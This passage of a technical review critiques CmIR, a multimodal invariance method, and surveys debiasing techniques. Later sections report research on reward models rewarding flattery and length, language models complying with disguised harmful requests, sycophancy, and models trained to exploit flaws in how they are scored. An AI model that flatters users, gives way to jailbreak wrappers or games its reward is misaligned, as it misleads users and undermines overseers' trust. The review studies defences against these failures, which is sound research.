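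| r = 0 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 4.0 | 0.17 | 1.28 | 2.39 |
| r = 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 2.5 | 0.18 | 1.01 | 1.84 |
| r = 1 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 1.6 | 0.27 | 0.81 | 1.36 |
| r = 5 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 1.14 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 1.06 |
| Content feature alone | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The penalty helps on shifted data. At r = 1 it cuts the error with an unrelated cue by more than a third, while slightly raising the error in training conditions. A method that only shrinks weights can therefore improve scores on a shifted test set, so CmIR's good scores on such a set are not enough to show that it has removed a cue.

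But the improvement comes from shrinking all predictions toward 0. Beyond r = 1, the content feature loses weight too. With the cue reversed, no value of r gets the error below 1, the error from always predicting 0. Using only the content feature gives an error of 0.5 throughout, but the penalty never leads to that rule.

The squared penalty is more favorable to CmIR than CmIR's own penalty. CmIR does not square its distances, and it has a separate encoder for each modality. If the content feature is in the words and the cue is in the face, and each encoder receives only its one feature, the linear penalty is proportional to |a| + |b|, and b stays exactly four times a at every penalty weight until both reach zero. If both features enter the same encoder, a and b follow the same path as in the table, but they reach zero at a finite penalty weight.

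The ratio also moves in the wrong direction when the cue is the weaker predictor. If the two noise variances are swapped, the cue starts with a quarter of the content feature's weight, and the penalty raises it towards an equal share. The penalty spreads weight across correlated features, so whether it helps depends on how the model weighted them initially.

### Shrinkage in experiments

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, study adversarial training, a related method that alters each input in the most damaging way within a size limit. They prove that for a linear model with a limit on the L2 size of the change, this adds a penalty on the length of the weight vector. In their setting, the content features contain all the information the inputs hold about the label, so an unpenalised model gives the spurious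 features no weight. With the penalty, the model gives them some weight, because spreading weight over correlated features shortens the vector.

They then compared twenty adversarially trained image models with ordinary ones on five benchmarks and found that the adversarially trained models relied more on backgrounds. This is indirect evidence about CmIR, because adversarial training uses worst-case changes rather than random noise. But in the linear case, both methods work through the same preference for short weight vectors.

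Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, are more favourable to L2 penalties. They state that L2 always reduces the size of the weights on spurious features, though it also suppresses useful features that nobody has identified in advance. They are right about the useful features, but L2 can increase the weight on a spurious one. Suppose Y equals X₁ exactly, with variance 1, and the spurious feature X₂ is X₁ plus noise of variance 1. Without a penalty, the weights on X₁ and X₂ are 1 and 0. With an L2 penalty of strength 1, they become 0.4 and 0.2. The proof by Hong and colleagues shows that L2 shrinks the weights on certain combinations of features, which does not imply that each feature's own weight shrinks.

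Tightening an L2 constraint can make a neural network rely either more or less on a spurious cue. Ortega (2026), in *Spreading a Shortcut Can Reverse AdamW's Advantage over L2*, trained a small network to separate handwritten zeros from ones and twos, with a block of extra inputs that matched the label 95% of the time. As he tightened the L2 constraint, the network relied more on the extra inputs. At the training loss he used for comparison, it classified 98.2% of digits correctly when he removed these inputs but only 46.9% when he reversed them.

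The form of the shrinkage matters too. Ortega also tested AdamW, a common training algorithm that applies weight decay differently and that Mai and Han also use. With the cue reversed, AdamW's accuracy was 76.8% when the cue occupied four inputs and 24.0% when he spread the same signal over 196, even though the cue was equally unreliable in both cases. L2 gave the same result in both. The penalty from Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction is closer to L2, because such noise has no preferred set of coordinates.

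*Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026) reports that moderate weight decay helped on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. With a planted cue that was right 95% of the time, accuracy on clean images peaked at about 58% under moderate decay. Weaker decay left the network relying on the cue, and stronger decay prevented it from learning at all. When the cue was always right, moderate decay did not help, and accuracy was 10.2%, about the same as guessing.

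Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, offer a partial explanation. They tested perturbations on simulated data, limiting the change to each feature separately. When the spurious correlation was moderately strong, the perturbations reduced reliance on the cue in a wide range of cases. When it was very strong, they still helped if the content feature was easier to classify than the cue, but increased reliance on the cue if the cue was easier. This is a problem for using noise as a general remedy, since the cues that cause the most trouble tend to be the easy ones.

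### Noise cannot supply the missing environment labels

A more ingenious encoder would not remove the basic difficulty. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that pooled inputs and labels do not determine which features are invariant. They give an example with two yes-or-no features, X₁ and X₂. In the pooled data X₁ agrees with the label 75% of the time and X₂ agrees 85% of the time, with independent errors. Two different worlds produce exactly these data:

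- X₁ agrees 75% of the time everywhere, while X₂ agrees 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. Here X₂ is the spurious cue.
- X₂ agrees 85% of the time everywhere, while X₁ agrees 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. Here X₁ is the spurious cue.

Adding noise to the pooled data by the same recipe in both worlds gives noisy copies with the same distribution too. CmIR would therefore learn the same model in both, and that model cannot rely on only the stable feature in each world.

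Lin and colleagues showed this problem in EIIL, a method that infers environments using an ordinarily trained model. EIIL scored 67.2% on the Coloured MNIST test set, where shape is the stable feature, but 17.8% on a version where colour was stable and shape was the spurious cue. IRM, which had the true environment labels, scored 66.4% and 84.7% respectively. EIIL did well on the usual benchmark because its built-in assumption happened to be correct there.

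CmIR also assumes that spurious cues are the features that noise disturbs. Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) make this kind of assumption explicit in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*. They define content as whatever stays the same when the input is altered, and prove that under certain conditions pairs of altered inputs are enough to isolate it. By that definition, a smile that remains recognisable under noise is content, even if its link to sentiment changes in new conditions. CmIR's theorems assume that spurious features vary enough across environments to reveal that they are spurious, and adding noise does not guarantee this.

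*Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) measures how much information the features contain about the environment label. This measurement can show whether simulated environments are able to have any effect, because the paper's penalty on differences between environments does nothing if the features contain no such information. CmIR's noise should pass this check easily at its higher settings. On CMU-MOSEI, where each vector has 150 features, noise of strength 1 adds about 150 to the vector's squared length on average, and noise of strength 5 adds about 3,750. The environments therefore differ in how noisy they are, but not in how often people smile when they are pleased.

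### What the probing test found

Mai and Han used CMU-MOSEI to test how well the two parts were separated. They trained new predictors to recover the noise strength and the sentiment from each part alone. The last row of the table gives the score for the best constant guess.

| Input to the new predictor | Squared error, noise strength | Accuracy, positive or negative | Correlation with sentiment score |
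|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant part | 2.04 | 87.8% | 0.793 |
| "Spurious" part | 0.87 | 62.8% | 0.001 |
| Nothing (constant guess) | 2.0 | 62.8% | none |

Always guessing 3 gives the error of 2.0 when the strengths 1 to 5 are equally common, because the squared errors of 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4 average to 2. The invariant part therefore gives essentially no help in recovering the noise strength, as the penalty is meant to ensure. (If the test also included clean clips as a sixth, equally common strength of 0, guessing would give an error of 2.9, and the invariant part would still contain some information about the noise.) The spurious part does contain information about the noise strength, since predictions from it have less than half the error of a constant guess.

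A predictor trained on the spurious part predicts sentiment no better than always answering "positive", and its correlation with sentiment is 0.001. Mai and Han take this as further confirmation that the spurious part contains non-causal information. But a spurious cue should still predict the label in an in-distribution test set, so if CmIR had moved such cues into the spurious part, the predictor should have beaten the constant guess.

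The spurious part seems to contain noise and other material unrelated to sentiment. Mai and Han's causal model assumes that the label is independent of the spurious part. That assumption fits random noise but not a smile that usually accompanies praise. If it holds, the encoder has either put any useful cues from the features in the invariant part or lost them. The reconstruction term discourages losing them, though Mai and Han do not report how accurately the decoder rebuilds the features. If the decoder is accurate, the smile is probably in the invariant part, which the model uses for prediction.

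A more informative test would use a cue with a known value for each clip, such as a smile detector's score, and check whether the new predictors can recover that score from each part.

### When noise does remove a cue

Some spurious cues are fragile, and a penalty on sensitivity to noise will remove those first. Suppose the cue in the two-feature example is ten times fainter, so that X₂ is a tenth of its previous value. Without a penalty, the model compensates by multiplying the weight by ten, and its predictions don't change. With r = 1, noise of the same size now drowns out the cue, and the cue's influence on the prediction drops from four times the content feature's to a fiftieth of it. A faint watermark or a slight hum on a recording might behave like this.

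If the content feature is the faint one, by the same calculation the penalty at r = 1 instead raises the cue's relative influence from 4 to about 81. In both cases the result depends on how large a feature is relative to the noise. That relative size can be partly an accident of how the earlier networks scale their features, and it need not be related to whether the feature's link to the label is stable.

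Partially disrupting a spurious feature can also help. In *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (2022), the task was to tell cats from dogs in images with a planted spurious feature. Randomly shifting the feature's position made it harder to learn and improved test accuracy, even when its location still separated the two classes.

The other way to make noise effective is to add it only to the cue. In the two-feature example, the ratio of the weights then becomes 1/(0.25 + r), which does fall towards 0 as r grows. At r = 5 the ratio is 0.19, and the error with the cue reversed is 0.61, compared with 1.06 for noise in both features. The content feature keeps a weight of 0.46, close to its ideal 0.5.

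Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, give the general conditions. Altering inputs works like an intervention on the process that generates them, provided that the change doesn't affect the true relation between input and outcome. The change can then reduce bias if it acts along the spurious features. In one of their examples, the noise lies only in directions that the true function ignores. CmIR's noise doesn't meet this condition, because it disturbs the words as well as the smile.

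In real tasks, we sometimes know which features to randomise. Hospitals stain tissue slides slightly different colours, and a model trained to detect tumours can learn to rely on the colour. In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) randomly varied the stain colour in training and raised accuracy on slides from new hospitals from 75.3% to 90.5%. Generic alterations that left such differences between hospitals in place did worse. Alterations intended to randomise every difference also did worse, because some of those differences help to identify tumours.

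For video, CmIR's noise would be a reasonable simulation if new clips differed from old ones mainly in feature quality, for example because of poor face tracking. Even then, real faults are unlikely to be independent across 150 features, and Mai and Han concede that their noise may not capture the complexity of real shifts. If the new speakers smile for different reasons, the simulation has to change the smile itself.

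## Simulating environments by changing a known cue

If we suspect that smiles will mislead a model, we can edit the smile instead of adding noise, then apply the paired penalty to the model's representations or outputs for the two versions. This can remove a cue almost completely, but it only works for cues that someone thought to edit.

### What an edit adds

In a linear model, the original and edited inputs differ only in the cue X₂, so their representations differ by b(X₂ − X̃₂), where b is the weight on the cue. The content feature cancels out, so the penalty does not constrain its weight.

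In the two-feature example from the previous section, we can replace each clip's cue with that of another clip chosen at random. With a squared-difference penalty of weight 10, the cue's weight falls from 0.67 to 0.02, and the content feature's weight rises from 0.17 to 0.49, close to its ideal 0.5. When the cue is reversed, the error is 0.52, whereas adding noise to both features never brings it below 1.

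The edit works because the person making it knows which feature is the cue, and the pooled data don't contain that information. With that knowledge, they can distinguish Lin and colleagues' two worlds, which can't be done with noise.

That person must also be able to change the cue without changing the correct answer, and whether this is possible depends on the task. Replacing "great" with "terrible" in a shoe review keeps the correct answer the same if the model predicts the product category, but not if it predicts the star rating.

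### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give the formal version of this aim. Let Z be the thing that should not matter, and let X(z) be the input as it would have been if Z had taken the value z and all else had stayed the same. Counterfactual invariance means that the predictor f gives every version of an input the same output:

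f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)), whichever two values z and z′ we compare.

Usually we observe only one of these versions, and it is hard to automate rewriting a review so that only its sentiment changes. Veitch and colleagues therefore look for patterns that counterfactual invariance must produce in ordinary data where Z is recorded. Their penalties need no edited pairs, but someone still has to specify the cue. The penalties use MMD to compare the model's outputs across values of Z. The marginal penalty compares outputs for all inputs, while the conditional penalty compares outputs only for inputs with the same label.

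The right penalty depends on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label. In film reviews, the label causes the text, because a reviewer's rating shapes what they write. Suppose that 70% of comedies and 30% of horror films in the training data have good ratings. A perfect model that ignores genre will still predict good ratings for 70% of the comedies and 30% of the horror films, and the marginal penalty counts this difference against it. The conditional penalty does not, because among well-rated films the model's predictions are the same for both genres.

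The text causes the label when readers vote on whether a review is helpful. Suppose that all book reviews are upbeat and all clothing reviews are gloomy, that half of each are detailed, and that readers find a review helpful if it is detailed or about a book. A model that uses only detail predicts "helpful" for half of the upbeat reviews and half of the gloomy ones, so it passes the marginal test. But among the reviews that readers voted helpful, only half of the upbeat ones are detailed, while all of the gloomy ones are. The conditional penalty would therefore reduce the model's reliance on detail, even though the model doesn't use sentiment.

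As an exception, the conditional penalty is the right one when the text causes the label, if the link between Z and the label is purely spurious and comes only from how people selected the data.

Passing the right test does not guarantee counterfactual invariance. In the helpfulness example, a model could label upbeat reviews as helpful if they are detailed and gloomy reviews as helpful if they are not. It would label half of each group as helpful, so the marginal penalty would be zero, but reversing a review's sentiment would always reverse the prediction. Veitch and colleagues regard this gap as a basic limit of data without counterfactual pairs.

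Their experiments support the theory fairly well. They fine-tuned BERT on Amazon reviews in which they had added a meaningless suffix to common words such as "the". The suffix was correlated with the star rating, and the rating causes the text. When they switched the suffix, the model trained with the conditional penalty changed its predicted label in 1.4% of cases. The lowest rate with the marginal penalty was 2.8%, and a penalty strong enough to achieve this made the model much less accurate.

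In a more natural test, Veitch and colleagues used sentiment as the cue and swapped positive and negative adjectives to check whether the model relied on it. On a task where the label causes the text, the model was more sensitive to these swaps with the marginal penalty than with no penalty.

The test sets also varied the link between sentiment and label. On the helpfulness task, the unpenalised model did worse than chance when the link was strongly reversed, while models with the matching penalty did much better but lost a little in-distribution accuracy. These test sets had links that were absent from training, but the cue was still sentiment.

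Counterfactual invariance can also discard useful evidence. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review, which is more helpful. A model invariant to enthusiasm cannot use the extra detail that enthusiasm produces, even if that detail predicts helpfulness in every environment.

### Randomised visuals in reinforcement learning

Simulators make it easy to produce exact pairs. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward, often from images of a simulated world. Domain randomisation changes colours and textures at random during training so that the agent will cope with new ones. In *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning*, Slaoui, Clements and colleagues (2019) found that this can slow or prevent learning, and tried a paired penalty instead.

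Their agent acts in only one version of the world. For each image s that it sees there, the simulator also supplies φ(s), the same scene with a different background colour. Training minimises

L_RL + λ · average of ‖f(s) − f(φ(s))‖²,

where L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss and f is the network's last hidden layer.

The first task was to balance a pole on a cart. When the background colours were drawn from half of all possible colours, the ordinary randomised agent learned slowly and ended with worse scores. The penalised agent learned about as fast as an agent that only ever saw a white background, and it scored well across the sampled colours. Its estimates of future reward also varied less with the background: their standard deviation was 3.7, compared with 6.2 for the randomised agent and 10.1 for the white-background agent.

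In a car-racing game with backgrounds of any colour, the agent trained with randomisation failed to learn, while the agent trained with the invariance penalty learned and coped with the colour changes. Weight decay did not help the agent handle new backgrounds, which fits the earlier argument that shrinking all the weights is a poor way to remove a particular cue.

All these scores come from colours within the range used for the penalty. Slaoui and colleagues also tested the pole-balancing agents on greys from white to black, and the darker half had never appeared in training. Both the randomised and the penalised agent did poorly outside the training range. The penalised agent had learned to ignore the colours it was shown, but not colour in general. Slaoui and colleagues conclude that the randomised range should be as wide as possible and include the conditions the agent will meet.

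They also compared hidden-layer matching with matching the network's outputs, a similar scheme that another group proposed independently at about the same time. On pole balancing, a stronger output penalty made behaviour more consistent across colours but interfered with training. A stronger hidden-layer penalty did not hurt performance on the white background. Their explanation is that the last layer, which chooses the actions, stays free to learn from reward alone. One small task does not establish that hidden layers are generally the better place for a penalty.

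Later work applied invariance to other parts of training. *Pre-training of Deep RL Agents for Improved Learning under Domain Randomization* (2021) first trains an encoder to turn a randomised image back into its standard version, then begins reinforcement learning. *VIBR* (2023) trains the value function, which estimates future reward, to be invariant, and needs no separate loss on the representation.

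### Length and flattery in reward models

A reward model scores a language model's responses, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that score highly. The reward model learns from pairs of responses in which people have marked the one they prefer. If people tend to prefer long or flattering responses, the reward model may learn to reward length and flattery even when they don't make a response better.

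Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, apply the penalties of Veitch and colleagues to this problem. They do not edit responses, because it is hard to say what a 100-word response would have been at 50 words. They sort responses into bins by length, or by whatever the cue is, and treat each bin much like an environment. The loss is

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) + λ · (sum of MMD over all pairs of bins),

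where r is the reward and σ turns a difference in reward into a probability that people prefer the first response. The conditional version of the penalty compares bins separately among chosen and among rejected responses.

To study flattery, they added "Yes, you are right." to the start of the chosen response in 80% of training pairs and the rejected response in the other 20%. They then trained Llama-3 8B, a language model from Meta, against each reward model and sampled 50 responses to every test prompt. The table gives the share of prompts for which all 50 responses contained the phrase.

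| Reward model | Phrase in all 50 responses |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 92.67% |
| Marginal penalty | 62.64% |
| Conditional penalty | 19.78% |

The causal argument explains why the conditional penalty did better. Of the responses with the phrase, 80% were chosen, so even a perfect reward model would score those responses higher on average, and the marginal penalty would penalize the model for that difference.

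The drop is less impressive than it looks, because a single response without the phrase removes a prompt from the count. A score of 19.78% is compatible with the phrase appearing in anywhere from 20% to 98% of responses. The user's suggested answer in these prompts is correct, so the test measures how often the model says "Yes, you are right", not whether it endorses errors. Since that phrase is the one from training, the result is no evidence about other kinds of flattery.

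*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) uses a more relevant test, which checks whether a reward model stays accurate when the wrong response is the flattering one.

For length, Wang and colleagues found that larger penalty weights made the reward model rank shorter responses higher. In their film review tests, where a concept such as comedy was linked to positive sentiment, the conditional penalty cut the bias for comedy from 20.1 to 8.0, but accuracy on reviews that mentioned comedy fell from 75.8% to 56.4%. The marginal penalty left more bias, at 12.4, but raised accuracy to 89.5%.

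Another experiment trained models on chat data and tested them on a separate set of hypothetical decisions about people, such as who should get priority for a kidney transplant. Average demographic bias fell from 0.121 to 0.058 with the marginal penalty and to 0.084 with the conditional one. This is better evidence of carry-over than the phrase test, though here too the penalty had targeted the cues being tested.

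Length is also not a purely spurious cue. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that part of the link between length and reward reflects real information, and argues that correcting one bias at a time redirects training towards other biases. It cites a finding that training a model to exploit only length bias or only sycophancy (the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong) also worsens the other.

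Other recent methods do edit the responses. *DynaCF* (2026) rewrites the chosen response to neutralise its formatting, wordiness or tone, then measures how much its lead over the rejected response changes and whether the preference flips. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) asks a language model which qualities should matter, such as factual accuracy, instead of naming the spurious cues. It then generates pairs that differ mainly in other respects and labels them as ties. This still requires prior knowledge of the qualities that should matter, though not of the cues, and it may treat any quality missing from the list as spurious.

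### Misleading wrappers in language models

With language models, the edit can be as simple as adding text to a prompt. A user might suggest a wrong answer to a question, or disguise a harmful request so that the model no longer refuses it. The right response is the same with and without the added text, so the original and edited prompts form a pair.

*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) introduces BCT, a method that matches the model's outputs on the clean and wrapped prompts. The model first answers the clean prompt, then is trained to give the same answer to the wrapped prompt. This needs no correct labels.

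Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compare BCT with activation consistency training (ACT), which matches the model's internal activations. Its loss is the average, over layers and words, of

‖h(wrapped) − h₀(clean)‖²,

where h₀ comes from the model as it was before training and stays fixed. A fixed target closes the rescaling loophole, since shrinking the activations no longer brings them closer to it. ACT compares only the stretch of text at the end that both prompts share, because training on every position proved unstable.

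Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues tested what perfectly matching the activations might achieve. They copied the clean prompt's activations into Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, while it read the wrapped prompt. This raised the share of wrong suggestions the model resisted from 49% to 86%. Copying a single layer's activations raised it to only 65%, so the cue acts through many layers.

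The table shows the results after training. The first three numeric columns show how often the model resisted a wrong suggestion (higher is better). The last three show how often it complied with disguised harmful requests from one test set (lower is better).

| Model | Resists, before | Resists, ACT | Resists, BCT | Complies, before | Complies, ACT | Complies, BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
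| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 64.0% | 61.7% | 54.4% | 16.9% | 2.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 82.4% | 80.0% | 71.3% | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 73.3% | 74.0% | 88.8% | 72.4% | 33.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 80.1% | 79.5% | 76.4% | 56.3% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% | 67.8% | 52.2% | 2.9% |

The two methods are about equal on wrong suggestions, and neither changed accuracy on ordinary questions by more than 2.5 points. BCT is far more effective than ACT on harmful requests, but it also makes the model answer fewer harmless ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash originally answered 98.1% of a set of harmless requests written to look harmful, compared with 95.2% after ACT and 73.1% after BCT. Using both methods together gave about the same result as BCT alone.

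Training the model to match outputs did not make its activations match. In Gemma 3 4B, BCT increased the distance between the clean and wrapped activations, while ACT hardly reduced BCT's loss. ACT's stricter requirement that activations match brought no clear gain in resisting cues, though it interfered less with answering harmless requests.

### Wrappers absent from training

Irpan and colleagues tested wrong suggestions on new questions but with the same kind of cue. They tested harmful requests with a mix of familiar and new kinds of disguise and reported a combined score, so we can't tell from that score how well the training carries over to new kinds.

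In a clearer test, Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, with suggested answers as the only cue, then tested it on eight other cues, including misleading examples and irrelevant facts. They measured how much more often the model gave a particular wrong answer, or changed its answer, when a cue was present.

On new questions with the trained cue, this rate fell from 23% to 3%. On the eight new cues, it fell from 43% to 27% on average. Part of that drop came from further training itself, since training on the model's own answers to clean prompts, without any wrappers, lowered the rate to 38%. Among the new cues, the rate fell by 71% for wrongly labelled examples but by only 5% for the order in which the model saw two options. When training used a single wording of the suggested answer instead of many paraphrases, the average reduction on new cues was 20% rather than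 37%.

A more recent comparison by Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, is less encouraging. They trained two small models on the same data using BCT, ACT, a method that matches attention patterns, and rate matching. Rate matching, from *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), rewards the model for giving the suggested answer about as often with the cue as without it.

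All four methods reduced the influence of the trained cue, but they had less effect on five new kinds of cue. On Llama-3.1-8B, BCT barely changed the influence of new cues. Rate matching generalized best to the new cues, although on the smaller model much of its advantage came from the model's tendency to answer D.

Moving the trained cue was often enough to make the training fail because, as with the background colours, the model had learned to ignore only the variations it was shown. Every cue in training came before the question. When Gupta and colleagues put the cue at the end of the prompt, ACT and attention matching removed less than a tenth of its harmful influence. Training with cues in four positions made BCT work at the end too, but halved its effect at the front on Llama.

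### When the clean answer is wrong or the cue is right

BCT and ACT use the model's own behaviour on clean prompts as the target, so they can reinforce existing faults. When training on harmful requests, Irpan and colleagues guarded against this by keeping only those that the model refused in undisguised form.

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied ACT and BCT to models they had trained to misbehave. In models trained to be sycophantic, ACT raised the rate of sycophancy by 18.8 percentage points on average and BCT by 10.0, though the BCT result was not statistically reliable. In models trained to exploit flaws in how they are scored, ACT cut the bad behaviour by 55.2 points and BCT by 48.5.

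They also tested a spurious cue directly by training on restaurant reviews in which mentions of "ambiance" correlated with particular ratings, then reversing the correlation in the test data. On average, BCT reduced the error rate by 13.2 points and ACT increased it by 9.5. But with 20 runs each, neither method helped or hurt significantly more often than expected by chance.

Another problem arises when the cue is sometimes right. Changing a user's suggestion does not change the correct answer, so it meets the condition for a fair edit, but a well-informed user's suggestion is still evidence about that answer. Gupta and colleagues found that all four methods reduced the influence of correct suggestions about as much as that of wrong ones. This follows from the objective, which a model can fully satisfy by ignoring every suggestion.

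Changing BCT's targets to account for whether the suggestion was right did not solve this. The models kept more of the benefit of correct suggestions but also resisted wrong ones less. Gupta and colleagues point to an approach that does not require consistency. It rewards correct answers and makes the cue right half the time, and models trained this way still perform well when the cue is right.

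## Comparing representations directly or through a separate predictor for each modality

A paired penalty can compare the representations of two copies of a clip, or the predictions a network makes from them. Mai and Han considered both for CmIR. Their invariance condition concerns the label's distribution given each modality's representation, so the penalty closest to it needs a per-modality predictor, a small extra network that predicts the label from the face, the voice or the words alone. Training then penalises

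Σ KL(p_e ‖ p_e′), summed over all ordered pairs of different environments e and e′,

where p_e is the predictor's output for the copy from environment e. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_y p(y) · log(p(y)/q(y)).

The two KL terms add up to zero only when the two predicted distributions are equal. If the face predictor gives praise a probability of 80% for one copy and 60% for another, the sum is about 0.20.

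CmIR skips the extra predictors and penalises the L1 distance between the representations themselves, which is enough to make the outputs match.

The KL penalty is closer to the condition but does not test it either. A test would estimate the label's distribution separately in each environment and compare the estimates for inputs with the same representation. A predictor shared by all environments always gives equal representations equal outputs, even if smiles mean praise in one environment and sarcasm in another. The KL penalty therefore checks only that the output stays the same across copies of one clip, and neither version discourages reliance on a smile that remains recognisable under noise.

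### What the extra predictors cost

The extra predictors would make the model only slightly more complex, so Mai and Han's objection to the added complexity is weak. CmIR has 187.5 million parameters on CMU-MOSI. Three predictors, each with a 150-number representation as input and one hidden layer of 256 units, would add about 117,000 parameters, less than 0.1% of that total. They can also be deleted after training.

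KL is easy to compute even for regression, where the predictor outputs a single sentiment score and not a distribution. If we treat the score as the mean of a normal distribution with fixed variance σ², the KL divergence between two outputs is their squared difference divided by 2σ². In their comparison of the two versions, Mai and Han simply penalise the difference between predicted scores.

Their remaining objection, that a poorly trained predictor can make the penalty misleading, is more serious. A predictor that gives the same output for every input makes the KL penalty zero, whatever the encoder does. Training the predictor on labels helps, but some modalities reveal little about the label on their own. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026), a network trained to recognise seven actions from sound alone got only 28.5% right in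 new environments. Such a weak predictor's outputs may hardly change between copies because they hardly depend on the input.

The problem is worst when a modality matters only in combination with another. Suppose that a clip is sarcastic whenever the smile and the words disagree, and that smiles and kind words each occur in half the clips, independently. The best predictor that uses only the face then always outputs 50%, so the KL penalty on the face is zero even if the noise turns every smile into a frown. But the output of the fused predictor, which receives all the modalities together, would change because it depends on the smile. *On Uni-Modal Feature Learning in Supervised Multi-Modal Learning* (Du, Teng and colleagues, 2023) calls such information paired features. It mentions answering questions about pictures as a task where testing one modality alone is pointless, since the same picture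 has different answers for different questions.

### A stricter requirement

The direct penalty covers the sarcasm case because it penalises any change in the representation, but this means it also penalises harmless changes. Suppose the face representation is two numbers, and the face predictor uses only the first. The original clip has the representation (1.4, 0), for which the predictor gives praise a probability of 80%. The table shows three possible representations of a noisy copy.

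| Noisy copy | Probability of praise | KL penalty | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.4, 0) | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| (1.4, 3) | 80% | 0 | 3 |
| (0.4, 0) | 60% | 0.20 | 1 |

The direct penalty is three times as large in the second row as in the third, even though the prediction is unchanged in the second row and the probability drops by 20 points in the third. If the fused predictor also doesn't use the second number, the direct penalty removes a harmless difference and may remove useful information with it. If the fused predictor combines the second number with the words, the difference can affect its predictions, and only the direct penalty detects it.

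Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Invariance*, argue against suppressing everything that varies between environments. They point out that some of this information contributes little to prediction, some stays reliably predictive, and some affects the label differently from one environment to another. As an example of the second kind, speakers may be louder in one collection than in another, but a raised voice signals anger in both. Their method, FaShift, splits the representation into factors and measures how much each factor's distribution shifts, how much intervening on the factor affects the prediction, and how stable the factor is across environments.

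Switching from the direct penalty to KL would not achieve this. KL does not penalise variation that has no effect on the predictor's output, but it penalises any change in loudness that does affect the output, whether or not loudness is a reliable sign of anger.

### Collapse and rescaling

An encoder can reduce the direct penalty in two ways that defeat its purpose. It can collapse, producing the same vector for every clip, which discards the content features along with the cues. Or it can rescale, shrinking its vectors while later layers enlarge their weights, which leaves every cue in place.

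The prediction loss prevents complete collapse, since a constant representation allows only a constant prediction. But it does not necessarily prevent a single modality from collapsing. If the words are enough to predict most labels, the face encoder can collapse with little increase in the loss. A separate face predictor with its own prediction loss penalizes that collapse, provided that the face alone helps predict the label. The extra predictors can therefore be useful even when the penalty compares representations directly.

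Mai and Han rely on their reconstruction term to prevent degenerate solutions, but it does not prevent this one, because the decoder also receives the "spurious" part, which is long enough to hold nearly everything in the original features by itself. Without the reconstruction term, CmIR still scored 88.1% on CMU-MOSI, compared with 89.6% with it. The model as a whole had clearly not collapsed, but the face or voice representations could still have.

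Neither loss stops the encoder from shrinking its output, because the decoder can enlarge its weights just as the predictor can. Weight decay limits this by making large weights costly. Take one encoder weight u and one predictor weight v, whose product must stay at 1 to keep the predictions correct. Training minimises

μ(u² + v²) + λu,

where μ is the strength of weight decay and λu is the invariance penalty. Without the penalty, u is 1. With λ = 0.1 and μ = 0.01, it falls to 0.56, and with μ = 0.0001 it falls to 0.13. The measured difference between environments thus drops by 44% or 87% although the model's predictions have not changed at all.

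Fixing the length of every vector stops the vectors from shrinking, but they can still collapse to a constant, because a constant vector can have any length. Standardising each number in the representation to variance 1 across a batch of clips prevents both problems, since a constant has zero variance.

*MER-DG* (Yarici and AlRegib, 2026) uses a softer version of this. Its first term penalises any number in the representation whose standard deviation across the batch is below 1. An encoder could satisfy that by repeating one feature, so a second term rewards a large determinant of the correlation matrix. For two numbers with correlation ρ, the determinant is 1 − ρ², which is 1 if they are uncorrelated and 0 if they are copies. Yarici and AlRegib designed these terms to stop joint training from discarding features, but they would also discourage both ways of cheating an invariance penalty.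 They do not ensure that the remaining variation is useful, since random noise has variance too.

### The two versions compared

Mai and Han trained CmIR with each version on three datasets. MUStARD, the smallest, contains 690 clips from television series, labelled as sarcastic or not.

| Dataset and measure | With per-modality predictors | Direct distance |
|---|---|---|
| CMU-MOSI, positive or negative | 90.1% | 89.6% |
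| CMU-MOSI, seven sentiment levels | 48.4% | 49.8% |
| CMU-MOSEI, positive or negative | 87.4% | 87.8% |
| CMU-MOSEI, seven sentiment levels | 55.2% | 55.1% |
| MUStARD, sarcastic or not | 79.7% | 80.0% |

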